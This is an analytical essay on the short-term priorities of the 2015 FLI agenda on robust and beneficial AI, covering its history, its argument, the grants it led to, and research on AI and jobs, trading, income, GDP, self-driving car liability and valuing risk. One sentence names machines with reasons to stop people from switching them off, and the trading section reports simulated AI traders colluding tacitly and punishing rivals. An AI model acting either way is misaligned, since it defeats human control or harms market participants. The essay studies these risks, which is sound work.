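# The Short-Term Research Priorities in the 2015 FLI Agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark

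## The document and its case for research on present-day AI

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, is a research agenda that lists questions about artificial intelligence (AI) for other researchers to take up and briefly argues for studying them. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Daniel Dewey was then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. The first half of the agenda covers the AI systems of the time and their near successors, and the second half covers AI that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

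### Origin and versions

The agenda came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers wanted to find promising research directions, and they kept journalists out so that people would speak freely. The programme, listed in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), began with a morning of overview talks. Four long sessions followed, covering AI's economic impact, how and when anyone might build human-level AI, whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and law and ethics. The economics and law sessions match the first two sections of the agenda's short-term half. The third section, on computer science, is the longest in the finished document but had no session of its own.

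The same month, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter with the same title as its agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and pointed to the agenda for examples. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Geoffrey Hinton. On 15 January Elon Musk, who was listed as a speaker on the conference programme, pledged 10 million dollars to FLI for this kind of research. According to *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015), he gave the letter as his reason, saying that leading researchers were calling AI safety important and that he agreed with them.

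FLI then called for proposals, with a first deadline of 1 March, and referred applicants to the agenda for suitable topics. One early version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), is dated 23 January. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark reworded an item on weapons and cut a few technical suggestions before AI Magazine, the periodical of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, printed the agenda in its winter issue, but they kept the same structure.

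### Structure and terms

The short-term half has three heads:

- **Economic impact:** which jobs machines will take over and in what order, which markets AI will upset, what policies could soften the effects, and whether measures such as GDP still capture what matters.
- **Law and ethics:** who pays when a self-driving car causes harm, how a machine should weigh injury against cost, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the part computer scientists should play in all this.
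- **Computer science for robust AI:** four ways in which a system can fail its users, under the headings verification, validity, security and control.

Russell and colleagues explain the two adjectives in their title, "robust" and "beneficial". They write that AI should be good for society and also "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", meaning that AI systems do what we want them to do. They don't define "beneficial" further. "Robust" has a stronger meaning here than in most engineering, where it usually means that a system keeps working when conditions change. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) stayed closer to the engineering meaning in its *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015), which describes robust systems as ones that recognise their own limits and cope with faulty or hostile inputs.

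The authors' sentence treats doing what "we" want and benefiting society as one goal, without saying who "we" are. A debt collector's software may always do exactly what the debt collector wants and still leave society worse off. The economic questions raise the same problem, since a warehouse robot that works flawlessly still puts packers out of work. In practice, "robust" describes the computer-science research, and "beneficial" describes the research under the other two headings. FLI later weakened the promise of a guarantee. Its call for a second competition in 2018 asked only for benefits with "some guarantees", as quoted in Conn (2018), *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*.

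Russell and colleagues never define "short-term", but the opening of the long-term half implies a definition. It describes some AI researchers' goal of building systems that learn with humanlike breadth and surpass people at most cognitive tasks. If there is a non-negligible chance of reaching that goal in the foreseeable future, they write, then "additional current research" becomes worthwhile. The word "current" shows that the long-term work, like the short-term work, was meant to begin in 2015, so the halves differ in their justification and not in their timing. Long-term research is worth doing only if AI has some chance of surpassing people at most cognitive tasks, a condition that doesn't apply to short-term research.

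### The argument

The case for the research takes up about a page, and the authors do not number its steps. In outline:

1. AI's effect on society is growing.
2. The field has mostly built techniques that are neutral as to purpose.
3. Useful work on steering the effects can start now.
4. So researchers should start it now.

For premise 1, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark describe a feedback loop. Once a technique leaves the laboratory and earns money, even a small improvement is worth a lot, which attracts investment that pays for further improvement. They admit that economists disagree about the exact nature of AI's impact and how to distinguish it from that of other information technology. This disagreement would be a problem for forecasting, but the premise depends only on the direction of the impact, which events since 2015 have confirmed.

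A technique is neutral as to purpose if it serves any goal equally well, as a route planner works for both ambulances and getaway cars. Premise 2 seems fair as history. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark hedge it with "largely" and name exceptions, such as a panel on AI's long-term future that met in 2008–09. But some of the research they recommend is also neutral. A proof that software meets its specification, or protection against hackers, would help a tyrant as much as anyone else. Premise 2 is therefore a good reason to study jobs, law and whether a specification was the right one, but a weaker reason to do the rest of the research listed under computer science.

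One could also read premise 2 as a claim that nobody else is doing this work. That claim is weaker for the short-term half of the agenda, because carmakers, for example, already have strong reasons to make their self-driving cars safe. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recognized this problem, and its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) told applicants that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor one for government or corporate funding. Safety research has more difficulty passing that test the closer it is to an existing product, but questions that no customer would pay to answer, such as how to support people who lose their jobs, can still pass.

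The short-term half is strongest on premise 3. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which nobody can do productively because nobody has set foot there. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the remark as an example of scepticism about advanced AI. The remark is no objection to research on cars and trading programs that already exist.

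Starting early has a drawback, though: methods for today's systems may not work on tomorrow's. Owen Cotton-Barratt won one of the FLI grants to model a trade-off of this sort. His project concerned superintelligence, but the considerations in his summary, published in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, apply more widely. Future systems will probably not share present architectures, which is a reason to build general research capacity. On the other hand, people are better at answering questions close at hand, and near-term work has to be done now if it is to be done at all, whereas more people will be available later to work on distant problems.

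Research that can start now does not always address the AI systems that end up mattering, and the grants from FLI's competition offer some evidence of this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, helped fund the competition. Its staff remarked in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects. Deep learning later became the basis of nearly every leading AI system.

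The conclusion does not quite follow from the three premises. It also requires that the work be worth doing instead of whatever else the same people would do. Russell and colleagues defend the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance, which justifies a modest expense even though a fire is unlikely. They offer no similar argument for the short-term half. But they ask only that some researchers do some of this work, which probably explains why the letter's signatories included both Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, and Oren Etzioni, who argued in print the next year that experts see no such threat.

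Some unnamed critics called the agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a label Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest". They reply that AI's growing capabilities give it a growing potential to affect society, and that researchers have a duty to make the effect a good one, which they believe is possible. The agenda also opens by suggesting that AI might help end disease and poverty. This convincingly answers the suspicion that they dislike AI, and the founders of DeepMind would have been unlikely to sign an attack on their own work. It is less convincing as a reply to critics who fear the consequences of raising such concerns, whatever the motives. Open Philanthropy listed one such consequence, counterproductive regulation, among the risks of funding the field, though on balance it expected its grant to make such regulation less likely.

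### What "short-term" mixes together

Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, then at Oxford and Cambridge, object to the prominence of the whole practice of sorting AI research into near-term and long-term. They do not discuss the agenda, but its two halves are a clear case of the practice. In their view the two labels bundle four questions:

- **Capabilities:** does the research concern today's systems or much more advanced ones?
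- **Impacts:** does it look at immediate effects on society or at effects much further off?
- **Certainty:** are those effects well understood or speculative?
- **Extremity:** does it take in effects of every size, or give priority to the very large ones?

Each is a matter of degree, and a project can be near on one and far on another. Bundling them together also leads people to argue without addressing each other's points. In a response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Etzioni dismissed the threat from superhuman AI, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out in a reply that Bostrom's argument does not depend on superhuman AI coming soon.

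A good test is the agenda's question of how AI's ability to interpret surveillance footage, phone calls and emails should interact with the right to privacy. If a city ran face recognition of the quality available in 2015 on every street camera, the impact could last a long time, because the records can outlive the government that collected them and people who grow up under the cameras may stop expecting privacy in the street. How far that would go is speculative, and if many countries did the same, the effect would be very large. The item is therefore near-term on capabilities but not clearly near-term on the other three dimensions. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise almost the same case when they ask how data-hungry applications might change privacy norms over the long run.

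Another example from the short-term half, besides privacy, is the question of what makes a population flourish when it does not need to work. Russell and colleagues offer ancient aristocrats and present-day citizens of Qatar as precedents, but few readers in 2015 can have expected that a whole society would soon not need to work.

The objection applies more to the label "short-term" than to how the agenda divides its topics. If the label refers only to the capability of the systems studied, it uses just one of the four dimensions, and the first half can include lasting or speculative effects of present-day systems. Readers who rely on the word alone will expect quick, well-understood problems there and miss part of what it contains.

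The distinction between short-term and long-term research is thin, even as a distinction between capabilities. Russell and colleagues use the same four robustness headings in both halves, and they begin the long-term discussion of verification by "reprising the themes of short-term research". Proofs about ordinary software become groundwork for proofs about systems that rewrite themselves, and the problem of human control extends from vehicles to machines that have reasons to stop people from switching them off. The two halves still differ in what a reader has to believe to accept them. Someone who puts the chance of AI surpassing people at zero can accept the whole first half but has no reason to fund the extra research in the second. As systems improve, problems move from the second half into the first.

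### What the grants bought

When FLI gave out Musk's money, it gave priority to research on keeping AI robust and beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". It gave near-term problems the same priority only where solving them was likely to be an important first step toward long-term solutions. FLI expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics together, and 15% on education.

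In July 2015 FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of the money. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a centre for AI policy at Oxford and Cambridge. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later summary, gives a lower total of $6.5 million.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after the projects had run for a year and a half. By FLI's count the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Those figures measure activity, and taking part in a workshop is not much of an achievement. The reviewers' own judgments are more informative:

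- They thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine more promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have paid for them itself.
- Six grants went to policy and strategy. The reviewers suspected that some of this work would have happened anyway, and doubted that Open Philanthropy would have wanted to fund it.
- Eight went to people and organisations in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, who might well have pursued similar projects without the money.
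- About eight of the 37 had been "below the bar" until Open Philanthropy contributed. Six of those had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

The review also made Open Philanthropy more worried about relabelled work, meaning proposals that address AI safety in name only while the researchers carry on with what they would have done anyway. The agenda is so broad that anyone already verifying software or studying labour markets could find a heading for their work. The short-term half cites existing work as its examples, so a funder would probably struggle to identify relabelled work there from a proposal alone.

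Influence on public funding is harder to trace. According to the review, an NSF programme director contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then pressed for wording similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. The resulting NSF letter, dated 28 August 2015, invited research on systems that monitor themselves and "behave as intended". It brought no new funds, and its signatory described it as "neither a special competition nor a new program". The NSF later started a dedicated programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

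Dewey, who had co-written the agenda and helped FLI run the competition, took part in the review. By then he was Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from advanced AI, and the judgment about the four most useful projects is his. His co-authors were as closely involved in the funding, since Tegmark was president of FLI and Russell led one of the funded projects. Open Philanthropy disclosed Dewey's roles and reported low confidence in several of its verdicts because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. Still, the review is closer to a funder's self-assessment than to an outside evaluation. That makes the worry about relabelled work easier to believe, because it reflects poorly on the funders.

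In 2018 FLI spent another 2 million dollars of Musk's gift on ten projects about artificial general intelligence, AI with something like human breadth. FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna told Conn that this round was more narrowly focused than the first. None of the ten project titles mentions jobs, liability or privacy.

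## Economic effects: jobs, markets, income and measurement

One of FLI's 2015 grants funded a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. But most of the research on the agenda's four economic questions has come from elsewhere, mainly economics departments and central banks.

### Forecasting jobs

Exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, is easy to confuse with job loss, but the same exposure can lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or lower wages. Suppose AI does half of a bookkeeper's tasks, so that each bookkeeper can serve twice as many clients. If fees then fall and thousands of small firms stop doing their own books, the number of clients may more than double, and the trade would employ more bookkeepers. If the number of clients stays the same, half the bookkeepers lose their jobs, or they all stay on for less pay.

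For the order in which jobs will go, the agenda cites Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, were both at Oxford. They reached their famous figure of 47 per cent as follows:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they picked the 70 occupations they felt surest about and labelled each one 1 or 0. A 1 meant that, given enough data, the equipment of the day could do every task in the job.
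2. They described each occupation by nine ratings from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The ratings cover abilities they thought machines would find hard, such as finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others.
3. They trained a classifier on the 70 labelled cases. It learned how the labels varied with the nine ratings, and then gave all 702 occupations in their data a probability of being automatable.
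4. They added up US employment in every occupation with a probability above 0.7. The total was 47 per cent of about 138 million jobs, or roughly 65 million.

The last step is crude, since an occupation at 0.71 adds all its workers to the total and one at 0.69 adds none. Frey and Osborne tested the classifier 100 times by training it on half the labelled occupations and predicting the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows only that the labels fit the nine ratings consistently, because the classifier would reproduce any mistakes the researchers made about what machines could do.

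The classifier could also override the researchers' labels. They had labelled waiters as not automatable and judicial law clerks as automatable, but slides by Osborne list the probability of being automatable as 0.94 for waiters and 0.41 for the clerks. Frey and Osborne regarded this as a strength because it let the data correct doubtful labels, though these were supposed to be the occupations they were most confident about.

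The main objection is that people with the same job title do different work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn made it in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), using a survey in which workers reported their tasks. Frey and Osborne had put the risk of automation for bookkeeping clerks at 98 per cent, but about three quarters of the clerks in the survey did group work or had face-to-face contact. When Arntz and colleagues estimated the risk from each worker's own tasks, they found that 9 per cent of US jobs were at high risk.

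That figure is probably the better estimate of how many whole jobs machines could do, but it still relies on Frey and Osborne's original judgments. Neither figure covers a bookkeeper who loses half their tasks to machines and then loses the job. Neither is a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would be automated, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance.

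Their ranking of which jobs were most at risk has held up less well than their caveats. They expected the work of drivers, office staff and factory workers to be automated first, and found that risk fell as pay and education rose. Office work is still near the top of recent rankings, but much of the rest of the order has reversed. Channelwise's *How AI is redrawing the map of work* reports a task-based estimate that AI could automate more than a quarter of the work in law, finance, engineering and the creative professions, but less than a tenth in craft and industrial production.

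### What employment records show

By 2026 economists could look for actual changes in employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to language models.

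They found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the adjustment had not come through base pay.

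Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not estimate whether AI caused the gap. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that it is too early to blame AI, because the jobs exposed to it are largely ones people can do from home, and remote work spread after the pandemic. A firm might hire fewer beginners because they are harder to train remotely.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25:

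| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points |
| Remote work, graduates and interest rates | 8 points |

Remote work explains little of the gap, and education explains about half. The 8 points in the last row are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The role of education is hard to interpret. Something other than AI may have hurt the market for new graduates. But language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so AI may have hurt graduates in particular, and controlling for education would then hide part of AI's effect.

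The best evidence that AI is a cause comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that distinguish handing a task over to the model from working on it together. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, and the association weakened steadily with age. Neither remote work nor education would obviously produce this pattern. However, exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

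*Generative AI* (2026), a Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, examines hiring in France. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) gives the figures, which cover more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The difference shrinks with age, as in the US.

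A large fall in hiring need not reduce the number of people in work, however, because fewer people may be leaving their jobs too. If an office of a hundred goes from ten departures and ten hires a year to seven of each, hiring drops by 30% and the office still employs a hundred. Something like this may be happening in France, where Bergeaud and colleagues found that contract endings had also fallen. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported intensive use of AI and other firms. This is weak evidence that AI has no effect, because firms choose whether to adopt it, and those that do may have been growing faster anyway. The French data also have the remote-work problem, because the more a job is done remotely, the easier it is to automate, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

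The 7.5% fall in the least exposed French occupations suggests that something besides AI, such as a weak economy, also held back the hiring of young people. AI could still have had a further effect in exposed jobs. Sweden may have seen both effects. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their* (2026) links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to the economy, but reports that young people are finding it harder to enter AI-related fields while employment among older workers rises.

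AI has probably made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, at least in the US, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) points out that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway, so company announcements do not help much. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark worried that the losses would fall along lines of race, class and gender, but the clearest divide so far is age, which they did not mention.

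### Markets with AI traders

The agenda's second question is about markets in which AI learns to predict people and prices. Russell and colleagues suggest looking for very complex markets that richly reward anyone who can navigate the complexity, such as finance and insurance. A trader who predicts prices better makes more money, but this may make the market as a whole work better or worse.

Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, won one of the 2015 grants to study how AI traders might threaten the financial system. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), Xintong Wang and Wellman simulated a market for a single security. Some simulated traders ignored the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell, while others used its past and present orders to estimate which prices would succeed. Wang and Wellman then added a manipulator, which bought the security,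 placed large buy orders designed to go unfilled, and sold once the apparent demand had pushed up the price. This tactic, called spoofing, is illegal in the United States.

A simulation like this can produce almost any result if the researcher fixes how many traders use each strategy. Wang and Wellman instead ran the market with many different mixes, recorded what each strategy earned, and looked for mixes in which no trader would gain by switching strategies. Without the manipulator, most traders did best by learning from the order book, which made prices more accurate. With the manipulator, fewer traders chose to learn, prices were distorted and the total gains from trade fell. But some learning remained profitable, and the market stayed open to manipulation because traders who learned from the order book were easy to fool.

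Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) that trading programs can collude without anyone intending it. They simulated informed traders that learned by trial and error and could not communicate. The programs came to trade less aggressively against each other and earned more than competition would allow. In some markets, they learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In others, they all wrongly learned that aggressive trading does not pay, and experimented too little to correct the mistake.

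Both results come from simulations with fairly simple learners, so they show what could happen but not how often. They still answer part of the agenda's question well, because they identify a feature to look for besides complexity and high rewards, namely many traders learning from the same signals or in the same way.

### Income without work

Russell and colleagues doubt that replacing lost wages would be enough if AI leaves many people without jobs, and write that "unemployment is not the same as leisure". They cite *Changing Identity* (2014), in which Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb used a long-running German survey that questions the same people every year. Unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than people in work, but their satisfaction rose substantially when they retired. People who retired from a job showed little change on average.

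Lost income and empty days alone don't easily explain this, because retiring doesn't fill an unemployed person's days and usually brings no windfall. But nobody expects a pensioner to work. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to live up to a social norm, and that retirement removes the norm.

The finding makes the agenda's comparison with aristocrats and citizens of Qatar more useful than it first appears, since neither group was expected to earn a living. The finding also has limits, because people retire at an age when their friends are retiring too, and most people regard a pension as earned. Neither would be true for a 30-year-old whose job has gone to a machine, though the expectation of earning a living might weaken if enough people were in the same position.

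The agenda also asks for research on basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. One of the largest American trials of unconditional cash ran from 2020 to 2023 in Texas and Illinois. OpenResearch, a non-profit, gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes 1,000 dollars a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people 50 dollars a month. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported that recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be in work than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about 1,500 dollars lower.

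The difference in payments was 11,400 dollars a year, so recipients earned about 13 cents less for every extra dollar they received and were still much better off. There was little sign that the money helped people find better jobs, but the drop in earnings was far from a mass withdrawal from work. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but both effects then faded.

Such a trial is weak evidence about a country where most work has disappeared, because the recipients knew that the payments would end, their neighbours were still going to work, and no one had to pay higher taxes to fund the scheme. It tests whether cash replaces income, which it plainly does. Hetschko and colleagues' results suggest that people would also need a respectable way of not working, which cash does not provide.

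### Measuring welfare when AI is free

The agenda's last economic question is whether real GDP per person, the usual measure of prosperity, captures the benefits and harms of an economy that relies heavily on AI. GDP adds up what people pay for final goods and services. Governments often treat it as a measure of welfare, though it was never meant to be one.

Suppose Ana pays a translator 100 dollars to translate a family letter. The translation is worth 140 dollars to her, and the translator would have done it for 60, so each gains 40 dollars, for a combined gain of 80. The payment adds 100 dollars to GDP. The next year, a free AI service does the job equally well, at almost no cost to the company running it. If Ana saves the 100 dollars and nothing else changes, GDP falls by 100 dollars. Ana now gains the full 140 dollars and the translator gains nothing, so their combined welfare has risen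 by 60 dollars.

This rise in combined welfare assumes that the translator's time is worth 60 dollars in some other use. If the translator has no other work and gets nothing from the free afternoon, the whole 100-dollar fee was gain. Combined welfare is then 140 dollars both before and after the change, and AI has only moved money from the translator to Ana. If being out of work makes the translator miserable, combined welfare falls. GDP falls by 100 dollars in all three cases, so it doesn't show whether welfare rose, fell or stayed the same.

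Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, also helped develop a proposed remedy called GDP-B, in which the B stands for benefits. Researchers ask people whether they would give up a service for a month in return for a stated sum, and pay some of them to actually do it. By varying the sum, researchers can work out what the service is worth to its users, subtract what they pay, and report the remainder alongside GDP. Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2025. American users wanted 98 dollars on average to go without it for a month. With about 82 million users, this came to about 97 billion dollars for 2024, very little of which appears in GDP.

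The figure depends on how the question is asked, because people generally ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. A more serious problem for the agenda is that the figure includes Ana's gain but leaves out the translator's loss. Russell and colleagues wanted measures of "the benefits and detriments" of automation, and GDP-B covers only the benefits.

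## Liability, machine ethics, autonomous weapons and privacy

Courts hear from people whom a machine has injured and almost never from people it has spared, so liability law has the opposite bias to GDP-B. The agenda's first question about law and ethics concerns this bias.

### Liability for self-driving cars

Russell and colleagues write that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on US roads each year, carmakers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Nobody would know which 20,000 people had been saved, including those people themselves, but the families of those still killed would know whom they had lost, and they could sue a few rich companies instead of thousands of drivers with modest savings.

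These families might have a fair complaint, because the 20,000 who still die could include people who would otherwise have lived. If the software fails to detect a cyclist at dusk whom an ordinary driver would have seen, and the cyclist is killed, the new technology caused that death. A lower national average does not answer the family's complaint.

Whether the lawsuits would deter carmakers depends on how much carmakers have to pay for each death. Many US states require drivers to carry only about 25,000 dollars of insurance against killing someone. If families now recover an average of 200,000 dollars per death, 40,000 deaths cost drivers and their insurers 8 billion dollars a year. If deaths then fall by half and juries award 5 million dollars against a carmaker for each of the remaining 20,000, carmakers would owe 100 billion dollars a year. Even with half as many deaths, the total rises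 whenever the average payout more than doubles.

But carmakers can pass the cost on by building an insurance premium into the price, as Vladeck (2014) points out in *Machines Without Principals*, the agenda's source on liability. Spread over roughly 280 million US vehicles, 100 billion dollars is about 360 dollars per vehicle a year, and owners would no longer have to insure against their own driving mistakes. The total is also based on the far too pessimistic assumption that every death leads to a successful claim. Liability is probably the most serious deterrent for a young company with a few thousand cars on the road, which can't yet estimate its risks and might not survive one large verdict.

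Vladeck thinks ordinary product liability law is adequate when someone can trace a crash to a fault in the car. He adapts a 1957 Louisiana case in which a car hit a Mrs Arnold after she hurried into a New Orleans street. The court excused the driver because a human being does not have the reactions of a robot. Vladeck expects courts to compare a self-driving car with other self-driving cars instead. If the industry standard is to stop for anyone detected 12 feet away, and the car detected Mrs Arnold at 15 feet and still hit her, she probably wins. If the standard is 15 feet and the car detected her at 12, she has to hire an engineer and an economist to show that a better design would have been worth its cost.

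So a maker could not defend itself simply by proving that its cars are safer than human drivers. Courts do sometimes consider the lives a product saves, though. Vladeck cites a 2003 ruling that a jury could reasonably find a Hyundai airbag not defective because the system saved many more lives than it took. Liability seems to depend on whether the maker could have avoided the harm at reasonable cost while keeping the benefit.

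Crashes that nobody can explain are harder. Vladeck imagines a car whose designers instructed it to steer into a wall rather than hit a person. It brakes gently instead and hits Mrs Arnold, although every part worked. For such cases he proposes strict liability without proof of a defect, with the cost shared among the companies that designed, programmed and built the car. He gives four reasons:

- People injured through no fault of their own deserve compensation.
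- The companies can absorb the loss or spread it through prices.
- The money is better spent on the injured than on lawyers and experts.
- Predictable costs may encourage innovation more than an uncertain search for fault.

His own example fits the first reason badly, since Mrs Arnold ran into the road. The saving on legal fees is also doubtful, because someone still has to decide whether a crash was inexplicable or merely unavoidable, and a company that pays only for inexplicable crashes has good reason to argue that a crash was unavoidable.

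Vaccines may be the closest precedent for the agenda's joke, since they also injure a few identifiable people while saving others who can't be identified. A 1986 US law set up a compensation fund financed by a tax on vaccine sales, and most claims end without a lawsuit. Vladeck mentions the fund as a similar system but wants the courts to run his own scheme. He notes that no-fault car insurance in the US did not work as its supporters expected.

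The main options differ in what they ask of the injured person:

| Rule | What the injured person must show | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody was careless | The careless person or company |
| Product liability | The car was defective, even if its maker took care | The maker |
| Vladeck's strict liability | The car failed and nobody can explain why | The companies behind the car, jointly |
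| Insurer pays first | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the maker |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps product liability but makes a defect easier to prove. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules. Courts must presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption. A better model or update does not by itself make the earlier version defective, which removes one reason for a maker to hold back improvements.

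However, makers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Vladeck's inexplicable crash comes close to meeting this condition. Member states may drop this defence, as Finland's draft law does, but the law firm Covington (2025), in a post updated in June 2026, lists nine that have chosen to keep it, including Germany. On product liability alone, Mrs Arnold might therefore win in Finland but lose in Germany, though she could still be compensated under other national rules on traffic accidents. Only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that about a third of member states had published drafts.

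Under a British act of 2018, the insurer compensates people hurt by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 added a licensing scheme. Authorised cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a company is responsible for how each car drives, and the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the car's driving. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Of the four rules, Britain's probably suits the agenda's problem best, because Mrs Arnold would not need to hire an engineer, and a careless maker would still face a claim from an insurer that can afford one.

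The best-known US verdict concerns a car that was not fully self-driving. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone. Tesla's share was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The size of the award supports the concern in the agenda about rich defendants, but the case depended partly on how a car should share control with its driver, a question that does not arise with a robotaxi.

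By contrast, Waymo's robotaxis have led to far fewer insurance claims than human drivers would have. A study by the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to mid-2024. It found two claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance, and nine for property damage, compared with about 78. Waymo helped write the study, and the distance was far too short to compare deaths, since American drivers cause little more than one per 100 million miles. Still, the reduction in claims was much larger than the 50% reduction in deaths used as an example in the agenda.

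### Weighing injury against cost

Russell and colleagues ask how a self-driving car should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near certainty of a large material cost. Economists' standard method is to value a reduction in risk by what people would pay for it. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,370 dollars to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay 13.7 million dollars to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure, called the value of a statistical life, for 2024.

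Suppose the only certain way for a car to avoid a pedestrian is to wreck itself, at a cost of 40,000 dollars. Dividing that cost by the department's value for a life, 13.7 million dollars, gives about 0.3 per cent. By this reckoning, the car should wreck itself only if the risk of killing the pedestrian is above roughly one in 340. The agenda mentions injury rather than death, and the department values a serious injury at about a tenth of a life, which would raise the threshold to about 2.8 per cent.

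The calculation leaves out who bears the risk. Such estimates come largely from people who accept small risks to themselves for higher pay. Here the pedestrian bears the risk and the car's owner keeps the $40,000. The owner can also easily insure against the loss of the car, but no payment can undo the harm to the pedestrian. A rule that gives strangers more weight than the formula does, perhaps several times more, seems easier to defend to people who never agreed to the arrangement.

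The trade-off is even more uncomfortable for a fleet. If a thousand cars each take a 0.2 per cent risk of killing someone to save 40,000 dollars, they save 40 million dollars and kill two people on average. Under the formula this is acceptable, because two lives are valued at only 27.4 million dollars. A human driver makes such a choice once, in a panic, but a company writes it down in advance, where a jury can read it. Vladeck finds it troubling that jurors applying the usual American test for a defective design already have to put a value on human life and weigh it against the cost of a safer product.

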